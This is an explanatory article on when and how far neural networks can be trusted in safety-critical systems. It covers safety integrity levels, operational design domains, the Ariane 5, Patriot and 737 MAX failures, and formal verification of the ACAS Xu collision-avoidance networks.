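# When and how far to deploy neural networks in critical industries

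## Safety-critical systems, neural networks and the conditions they are built for

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, or do major damage to property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, railway signalling and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For decades, the software in these systems only followed steps that programmers had written out. Some of these systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour engineers fit to data. One kind is the neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US researchers and engineers, lists medical imaging, self-driving vehicles, avionics and traffic control among the fields that already use deep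 neural networks.

Nobody has managed to write down rules that reliably pick a pedestrian out of a camera image, but neural networks do it rather well. The methods that made airliners safe, however, depend on somebody being able to write the rules down. So anyone who wants to put a network in charge of something dangerous has to decide when it may act, how far its use may extend, and how anyone will know when there is no longer reason to trust it.

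### What counts as safe enough

No system is free of risk. Engineers treat risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how bad it is, and they call a system safe when its risk lies below what society tolerates in that setting. The National Academies point out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between airline and military service.

Process plants and many other industries turn this into a design target using the safety integrity level, or SIL. It comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, her course text for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that a SIL belongs to one safety function ("close this valve when the pressure gets too high") and never to a whole system. If a plant needs the function less than once a year, the target is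 a probability of failing when called on. If the plant needs it more often, or all the time, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure when called on | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

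A function that fails once in 200 calls falls within SIL 2. If the pressure would otherwise exceed the safe limit once a year, the plant can expect an unprotected event about once in 200 years.

These figures are less certain than they look. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a tutorial from an industry group, works through a shut-off system with three pressure sensors, two of which must agree, and two valves, either of which is enough. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. A larger allowance for faults that hit several sensors at once lowers it to 717, and an allowance for yearly tests that miss some faults lowers it to 295. All three results fall within SIL 2, but changing the assumptions cut the calculated risk reduction by more than half with the same hardware.

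The calculation also covers only random hardware failures, meaning parts that wear out or break. It doesn't cover design mistakes, which are present in every copy from the first day and don't appear in failure-rate tables. The standard deals with design mistakes by prescribing how people must work: what they specify, which programming languages they use, and who checks the result. These rules get stricter as the SIL rises. A SIL is therefore a number plus a set of required working practices, and neural networks cause most of the difficulty with the practices.

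Aviation has its own famous number. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each such condition must have a probability on the order of one in a billion flight hours or less, and no single failure may bring one about. The number goes back to Concorde. British officials in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and put roughly a tenth of them down to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance out equally:

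10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

So the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition separately, and an aircraft with a hundred such conditions could meet it and still have one catastrophe every ten million flight hours. The FAA warns that the limit is not a target for the accident rate, and that meeting it on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The approach as a whole has worked very well. At the 2022 rate for commercial jets, a person could expect to fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

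### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Conventional checking starts from a written specification. Lundteigen gives the example "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure." Engineers refine that requirement until it names a particular sensor, input card and valve. At each stage someone checks the result against the requirement it came from, and at the end a tester can raise the pressure and see whether the reactor trips.

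A network comes about differently. Engineers collect examples, say a million images *x* with labels *y* that mark the pedestrians. They choose a measure of error, the loss *L*, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers θ to make the average loss small:

(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's answer for the i-th of the n examples. The sum doesn't define a pedestrian, and it covers no image outside the n examples. The data hold the specification only implicitly, as Lundteigen puts it, so a reviewer has no written statement to check the program against. Reading the finished network doesn't help much either, since nobody can find a situation missing from the training data by looking through millions of numbers. This largely explains why some industrial standards advise against AI in safety functions.

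Developers are left with testing the network on examples they held back from training and counting its mistakes. The score is valid evidence of how the network will perform on similar data, but it may mean little for other data. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train and test a system and the data it meets in use. Examples include snow on a road when every training image showed dry asphalt, and a new model of scanner in a hospital.

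The National Academies explain why it is hard to handle this problem by specifying what the training data cover and refusing all other inputs. Every image is far from every other image when compared pixel by pixel, so "close to the training data" has no obvious meaning. Many teams also train on data gathered for another purpose, without a plan for what to include. Existing methods have difficulty determining whether an input is familiar, so a network can return a wrong answer in the same form as a right one.

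### Thirty-six errors an hour

A classifier that decides ten times a second and is right 99.9% of the time makes 36,000 decisions an hour and gets 36 of them wrong. The loosest hourly target in the SIL table allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so the classifier seems to miss it by a factor of 3.6 million.

That conclusion would be a mistake, though respectable sources have drawn versions of it. The National Academies, for example, compare a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with subsystem failure rates below 10⁻⁹, and judge the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. They may well be right about the difficulty, but the first figure counts wrong labels per photograph and the second counts failures of a complete subsystem, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

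Most of the 36 errors do no harm. Each lasts a tenth of a second, until the next image arrives. Many don't change what the car should do (a van labelled as a lorry is still something to avoid), and many happen when nothing is near. A sensible designer also doesn't let a single image trigger hard braking, and combines the camera with radar or other sensors.

How the errors cluster matters far more than how many there are. Suppose the car fails to brake only if the classifier misses a pedestrian in five consecutive images. If errors were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. Such a run could begin at any of the 36,000 images in an hour, which gives about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ failures an hour, well below the SIL 4 limit. But consecutive images are nearly identical, and whatever caused the error in one is usually still there in the next. With the same 99.9% accuracy, all 36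 errors could come in a single stretch of 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres.

An engineer converting an accuracy into a safety integrity level (SIL) would need to know which errors are dangerous, how long they last, how often the situations that cause them arise and what the rest of the system does in the meantime. Redundancy also helps less than it does with hardware, because three copies of one network will misread the same image in the same way, whereas three pressure sensors rarely break in the same minute. Even the 99.9% accuracy holds only while conditions resemble those of the test.

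### The envelope of valid use

A system's envelope of valid use is the full set of conditions under which there is evidence that it is safe enough. Engineers worked with such limits long before machine learning. As Ryan and McDermid (2024) note in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a safety case, the document developers in many industries use to justify a system, is by definition an argument about a specific application in a specific operating environment.

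Each industry has its own name for the conditions a system is built for. Pilots and aircraft designers call them the "flight envelope", which at its simplest means the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. The FAA expects equipment to work throughout the normal envelope in the flight manual, and in environmental conditions no harsher than those its makers qualified it for. In medicine, the term is "intended use", meaning the patients, users, equipment and purpose for which a regulator has authorised a device.

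For cars, the conditions a system is built for are called its operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International, the engineering society behind the usual vocabulary of automated driving, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar definition, which it extends to any AI-based system. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned component inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes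 the lack of further guidance for developers on how to define either. Since 2025, EASA has been working on proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

SAE also grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the grade largely determines who must respond when the car reaches the edge of its ODD. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. Both levels count as driver assistance, so the human must supervise at all times. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 3 driver may stop watching but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over inside its ODD, which may be as narrow as dry motorways in daylight. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

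Writing down an ODD is harder than its definition suggests. Christensen and colleagues distinguish the parameters and their ranges from how the parameters affect each other. The ranges are often obvious, but the interactions, such as how tightly a car can turn at a given speed or how fast an aircraft should land in given weather and visibility, can be almost impossible to specify in advance. They conclude that any ODD remains an approximation of real conditions.

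### Conditions declared, covered and met

A system has at least three sets of operating conditions: those the designer declares, those the evidence covers, and those the system actually meets. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which all three differ, involving a learned component that operates during takeoff.

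- The declared conditions run from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.
- Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff. If airlines use the component on them, the conditions it meets extend to Mach 0.5.
- There is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, so the conditions that the data cover begin at 0 feet.

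A takeoff at Mach 0.2 from a low-lying airport is within the declared operating conditions, but the data does not cover it. The designers can collect more data or have another part of the system handle such airports. A cargo aircraft at Mach 0.45 is outside both the declared conditions and the data, so either the requirement is wrong or somebody has to keep the component off cargo aircraft. In a sound deployment, the declared conditions include all those the component meets in use, and the data covers all the declared conditions. Either can be true without the other.

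There are four main ways for a system to end up outside its envelope:

- **Reuse in a new setting.** Somebody takes a system with a good record and installs it in a faster vehicle, or in a hospital with different patients. The record comes along, though the evidence behind it was about the old setting.
- **Use against instructions.** A driver reads messages while a Level 2 system steers. Where a designer could reasonably have predicted this, engineers call it foreseeable misuse, and ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, counts it among the risks to address.
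- **Change in the world.** The system stays where it was, and the roads, the patients or the habits of its users change around it.
- **A gap that nobody noticed inside the declared conditions.** Kaakai and colleagues call the data in such a gap "novelty": inputs that satisfy every parameter on the designers' list, and that would have fallen outside if the list had been one parameter longer.

The unnoticed gap is the worst of these, because checking the listed parameters won't reveal it. Ryan and McDermid give the example of an image-recognition network that labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. No one writing an operational design domain (ODD) for a city would think to list murals. Ryan and McDermid argue that the conditions a network can handle depend on patterns in arrays of numbers and needn't follow human categories such as fog or rain, so a more detailed ODD may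 mostly add false confidence. They would rather probe the trained network to find where it goes wrong, but are unsure how feasible that is.

EASA asks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely "within its declared operational domain". For any particular system, this leaves several questions open. Who set the domain, and did they state it in numbers, in descriptions of roads and weather, or in unwritten assumptions about what users would do? What evidence covers it? When the system leaves the domain, does a person have to notice, or does a runtime monitor (a separate check that runs during operation) detect it? What fallback then takes over? Who may widen the domain later, and on what grounds?

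## Ariane 5, the Patriot battery at Dhahran and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Ariane 5 rocket, the Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner contained no neural networks. Programmers had written out every step of their software. In each case the software looked sound, but people used it in conditions for which nobody had properly analysed it. Investigators can at least trace conventional software step by step, so they could find the assumption that failed, in one case down to a single instruction.

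### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 took off uncrewed on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The rocket and its cargo were worth $500 million, according to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to a calculation that served no purpose on this rocket.

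The calculation ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures which way the rocket points and how it moves. Before launch, the unit must align itself by finding north and the vertical while the rocket stands still. On the older Ariane 4 this took 45 minutes or more, so if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the team could miss a short launch window. To allow a quick restart, engineers let the alignment routine keep running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different launch preparation and didn't need it, but its engineers reused the Ariane 4 software almost unchanged. The Board presumes that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

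So the routine was set to run until about 40 seconds after lift-off, even though the rocket's motion made its results meaningless once it left the ground. One of those results, the horizontal bias, grew with horizontal speed. The program converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the bias went outside this range and the conversion failed.

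The specification required the unit to report a failure and shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it had the same hardware, ran the same program and sensed the same motion. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which used them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters broke away, and the self-destruct system fired.

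Shutting down and switching to a spare is a good response when a part breaks, since the spare is probably fine. The Board attributes this design choice to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Both computers shut down although neither had a hardware fault, and the Board points out that they could have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's attitude.

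Engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected. They had checked every operation that could raise an error and found seven variables at risk. Because protection takes computing time and they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80%, they protected only four. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning, and no mention of it in the source code, where an outside reviewer might have seen it.

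The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Testers worked from those requirements, so they never tested the unit on Ariane 5's flight path, although they did subject it to harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would produce. Another team simulated many complete flights, but used a software model in place of the real inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they were supposedly already qualified and partly because the test electronics couldn't supply precise enough signals. The Board accepts these reasons as technically valid, but it sees a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

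The broken assumption was that the horizontal bias would stay below 32,768 while the alignment routine ran. Anyone with the planned trajectory could have checked this by calculation or simulation. The Board wants every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation" stating the restrictions that follow from how its makers built it.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the Dhahran air base never engaged the missile. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, explains why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

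The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. It expected crews to move often to avoid detection, so a battery would run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the batteries mostly stayed in permanent positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

A Patriot computer tracks a missile by predicting where it will be at the next radar look and processing only a region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction needs an accurate time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (it begins 0.000110011...), just as a third never ends in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot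 Missile*, showed that the GAO's figures match a value of 0.1 cut off after 23 binary places. The drift then follows in a few steps:

1. The stored value is 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.09999990463.
2. Each tick of the clock therefore loses 0.1 − 0.09999990463 = 0.00000009537 seconds.
3. A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks.
4. The total error is 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds.
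5. The GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which is 1,676 metres per second. In 0.3433 seconds it covers about 575 metres.

The same steps for other running times give the second and fourth columns below, next to the GAO's own figures.

| Hours running | Calculated drift (s) | GAO's drift (s) | Calculated shift (m) | GAO's shift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00343 | 0.0034 | 6 | 7 |
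| 8 | 0.02747 | 0.0275 | 46 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.06866 | 0.0687 | 115 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.16479 | 0.1648 | 276 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.24719 | 0.2472 | 414 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.34332 | 0.3433 | 575 | 687 |

The drift figures agree in every row, but the distances differ because the GAO's imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the speed in its own text. With either set of distances, the battery was searching the wrong part of the sky. Army officials said that a Patriot would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli users had measured a 20% shift after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50% at about 20 hours and five times that limit at 100 hours.

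Skeel noticed that nearly all the clock error should have cancelled, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses and the same slow clock would have timed both. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would misplace a Scud by less than two millimetres. Skeel later learned that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion while adapting the software to fast missiles, but hadn't inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a slow time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.34 seconds in the answer. The GAO doesn't mention this, though it records six software modifications during the conflict. If Skeel is right, the rounding error was nearly harmless until programmers partly corrected it.

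The Army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. Its officials assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for eight hours or more, and they never used the data to work out when a battery would stop being effective. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

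A rule that the computer must restart before it had run for 20 hours would have been enough, perhaps with a lower limit for safety. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. It would have given the battery a chance to fire, though it might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel reports serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to bring the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, describes in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) how Boeing expanded MCAS. The original design let MCAS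 move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided to use it at low speeds as well and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees.

In 2012, Boeing used simulator tests to rate an unwanted MCAS movement as "Major", two grades below "Catastrophic". It revisited this hazard analysis in 2016 and tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed. It rated that case "Minor" and kept the overall rating at "Major" because of the high-speed case, where the limit had hardly changed. According to the Indonesian conclusions quoted by AirInsight, a "Major" rating did not require a more rigorous analysis. The FAA's ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe did not apply either, because Boeing had not rated this failure "Catastrophic".

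In both rounds the simulator moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating what might cause the movement. One possible cause was a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls and immediately trim away the extra force on the column.

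On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew used their trim switches to bring it back up. With the reading still high, MCAS acted again five seconds after each correction, more than 20 times in about six minutes. All 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157. That crew apparently switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The motor later came back on and MCAS acted once more. On the flight before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had met the fault, used the cutout switches and landed. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never in the way Boeing had assumed.

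The FAA, too, had incomplete information about MCAS. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, *Reuters*, 2019) reported that an international panel found no evaluation of MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents. Another press story, *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, reported that the Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had not updated its stabilizer safety assessment in time for the FAA to reassess the larger movement. The first two items on the FAA's later list of what Boeing had to fix were the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands.

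The assumption that mattered was roughly that pilots would promptly counter an unwanted MCAS movement, even with the stick shaker and other alerts going. Boeing had already written down that pilots would respond promptly. It could have tested whether they would do so amid the alerts by feeding a false sensor reading into the simulator it was already using.

### What carries over to learned components

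It is much easier to know which condition to write down after an accident. The Ariane reviewers dealt with thousands of potential problems, and nobody can list every condition. Still, the search would have been short in all three cases. Ariane's engineers had a list of seven variables, the Army had a measured error that grew in proportion to time, and Boeing could have traced which alerts a bad sensor sets off. The numerical limits were also easy to test. A Patriot that still tracks accurately after 100 hours will do so after eight, so a single test at the extreme reveals a lot about performance at lower values.

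Part of this applies unchanged to neural networks. A network sits inside a larger system, and people can state the speed, altitude, camera model and software version for which they have evidence. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, a cargo aircraft exceeds the declared takeoff speed, which is the same mistake as Ariane's, and a written limit would catch it. The lesson about growth of authority carries over best, because designers can write down how far a network may move a control surface, and redo the hazard analysis whenever somebody wants to raise that limit, without knowing how the network reaches its answers.

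The Ariane Board recommended that reviewers identify all the implicit assumptions the flight code makes about the values it receives. Reviewers can do this when a particular instruction fails above a particular number, but it is harder in a neural network. A typical network applies much the same multiplications and additions to every image, so reviewers cannot point to one operation where it relies on the road being dry. The closest equivalent to a written assumption is that inputs in use will resemble the training examples, which nobody can check for images without an agreed measure of resemblance. Splitting this into checkable statements about conditions such as rain and darkness would not have caught the mural that a network labelled as a bus in Ryan and McDermid's example. Testing extreme conditions also gives limited assurance, since a network that works in heavy rain may still fail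 in light rain with a low sun.

Ariane's inertial unit detected its own error, but its designers had programmed the wrong response. A neural network given an unfamiliar image is more like the Patriot computer, which did not detect its error and kept calculating positions as they drifted away from the target. The Israelis found the drift because they had attached data recorders to their batteries. US commanders also had recorders but chose not to use them because they feared causing a shutdown. When nobody can determine a component's limits from its code, records from actual use may be the only way to discover some of them.

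The Board's first recommendation, to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off and run nothing in flight that the flight doesn't need, has no good equivalent for neural networks. Engineers generally can't find the part of a network that handles one situation and remove it. They can retrain the network, but that may change its behaviour elsewhere, so some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. The Board also held that software should be considered faulty until accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct. Taken literally, this would rule out most networks, because a score on held-back examples doesn't demonstrate correctness. It still seems right that a good record in one setting is no evidence for a new one until somebody has shown that the differences don't matter. How feasible this is depends heavily on the network's inputs. Engineers can write down a range for each of a handful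 of physical quantities and examine the behaviour in between, but they can't do this for a camera image.

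## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it uses a handful of physical quantities either to advise its own aircraft (the "ownship") to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to report that the ownship is clear of conflict with another aircraft (the "intruder"). Its designers stored the advice in a table, which researchers later trained neural networks to replace. Because these networks have so few inputs, researchers can prove how they behave over whole ranges of conditions.

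### From a table to 45 small networks

To build the table, the designers modelled encounters between two aircraft. They then scored each piece of advice in each situation using dynamic programming, which works backwards from good and bad outcomes. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.

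The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a version reduced by a factor of 180 that still has 120 million grid points. Each point has five scores, so the table contains 600 million numbers and takes up over 2 GB. A phone could hold this, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and the table would have to shrink to about 120 MB to fit on existing ones.

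Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers, which take up 2.4 MB, to reproduce the table's scores. The best and second-best advice often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network gave the same turning advice as the table in only 72–74% of cases. A heavier penalty for errors that could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%.

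The network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues split it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs at a time. It takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs the five scores. In the version that later researchers analysed, each network has six hidden layers of 50 units. Julian and colleagues tested their final networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. About one in 6,900 ended in a near mid-air collision, compared with one in 6,800 with the table, though the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

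The envelope is a list of numbers. Pagetti (2023), who works on certification at the ANITI institute in Toulouse, gives the operational design domain (ODD) of ACAS Xu simply as predefined ranges of inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took these ranges from the networks' training data:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (18.5 km) |
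| Direction and heading of the intruder | any angle |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

A computer can check with a few comparisons whether the aircraft is inside these ranges. The table also gives the desired answer at every grid point, so the training data have no large gaps and engineers can check the networks against it. Pedestrian detectors lack both the simple range check and the table of desired answers.

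### Turning a network into linear cases

Ten million simulations still leave gaps between the situations they try. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented an algorithm that can rule out errors in the gaps as well. One property they checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the ownship. They wrote the situation as a box of inputs, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

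- distance: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800
- direction of the intruder: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- heading of the intruder relative to the ownship: ψ ≥ 3.10 (almost exactly opposite)
- speeds: v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

In these networks the lowest score marks the best advice. A counterexample is therefore an input inside the box for which the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four:

s_COC ≤ s_WL, s_COC ≤ s_WR, s_COC ≤ s_SL, s_COC ≤ s_SR

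(W and S stand for weak and strong turns, L and R for left and right.) If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the box.

All these conditions are linear, and fast methods exist for deciding whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. The network's units make the problem harder. Each is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs max(0, *z*). A unit is active when *z* is positive and it outputs *z*, and inactive when *z* is negative and it outputs 0. The unit is linear within each case, so the problem splits into two cases at every unit.

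Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input *x* and two hidden units, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The output *y* is their sum. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 2 when *x* lies between −1 and 2. There are four cases:

| Unit computing max(0, *x*) | Unit computing max(0, −*x*) | Possible *x* | Output *y* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
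| active | inactive | 0 to 2 | *x* | 2 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −*x* | 1 |
| active | active | only 0 | *x* − *x* | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

In no case does *y* exceed 2, which proves the claim for every *x* in the range. If the claim had been that *y* never exceeds 1.5, the top row would have supplied a counterexample, such as *x* = 1.8. (The network computes the absolute value of *x*. Katz and colleagues write that its output always equals its input, which is wrong for negative inputs, so it is apparently possible to misread a network of two neurons.)

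With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can solve every instance quickly. Reluplex is practical because it can skip most of the cases. It treats the value entering a unit and the value leaving it as separate variables, allows them to be inconsistent at first, and then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only after trying to repair it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. In the small example, if *x* had to lie between 0.5 and 2, both units would be settled without splitting. In the real networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

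### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all 45. Their running times, given below in hours, exclude attempts that timed out.

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
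| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | ran out of time | – |
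| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for 1 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 5.5 |

Checking the properties took about ten days of computing in total, for networks that fit into 3 MB. The time needed depends heavily on the size of the input box. Checks of property 3, which covers a very small part of the envelope, took about 11 minutes per network, while the check of property 7, which covers almost all of it, timed out on a single network.

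The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network. They decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. This may well be right, but it means they did not need the property they had set out to prove.

### Keeping the table as a backup

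Ten properties leave most of the envelope unexamined. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, set a stricter condition: the network may act only where someone has proved that it agrees with the table. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the range of inputs into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table.
2. For each box, list the advice the table gives.
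3. Use verification tools to find all the advice the network could give anywhere in the box. A quick approximate tool handles the easy boxes, and exact tools such as Reluplex handle the rest.
4. If everything the network could advise is on the table's list, approve the network for that box. Otherwise, keep that piece of the table in memory.
5. In flight, a runtime monitor looks up the current box and selects either the network or the stored piece of the table.

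Damour and colleagues tried this for two aircraft at the same height with fixed speeds, which gave 304,000 boxes. The quick tool took about 15 minutes and the exact tools took 48 to 63 hours. For the networks that Katz and colleagues had analysed, the failed boxes took up 974 kB, which at 24 bytes each is roughly 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the total. Damour and colleagues also trained new networks to match the table as closely as possible. This reduced the failed boxes to about 4 kB, or some 170 boxes, which helped the hybrid more than a faster proof would have.

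Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same pace, checking them would take at least eight months of computing, which is feasible if many machines share the work. Damour and colleagues instead argue that their fixed speeds are the worst case most of the time. This argument is weaker than a proof, so anyone deploying the hybrid at other speeds should check those boxes too.

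Still, this is about as clear an answer as one could hope for on how far to let a network act. The table also serves as the written specification that neural networks usually lack. Few other applications have such a table, and Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, notes that EASA is drawing up separate guidance for systems developed from data.

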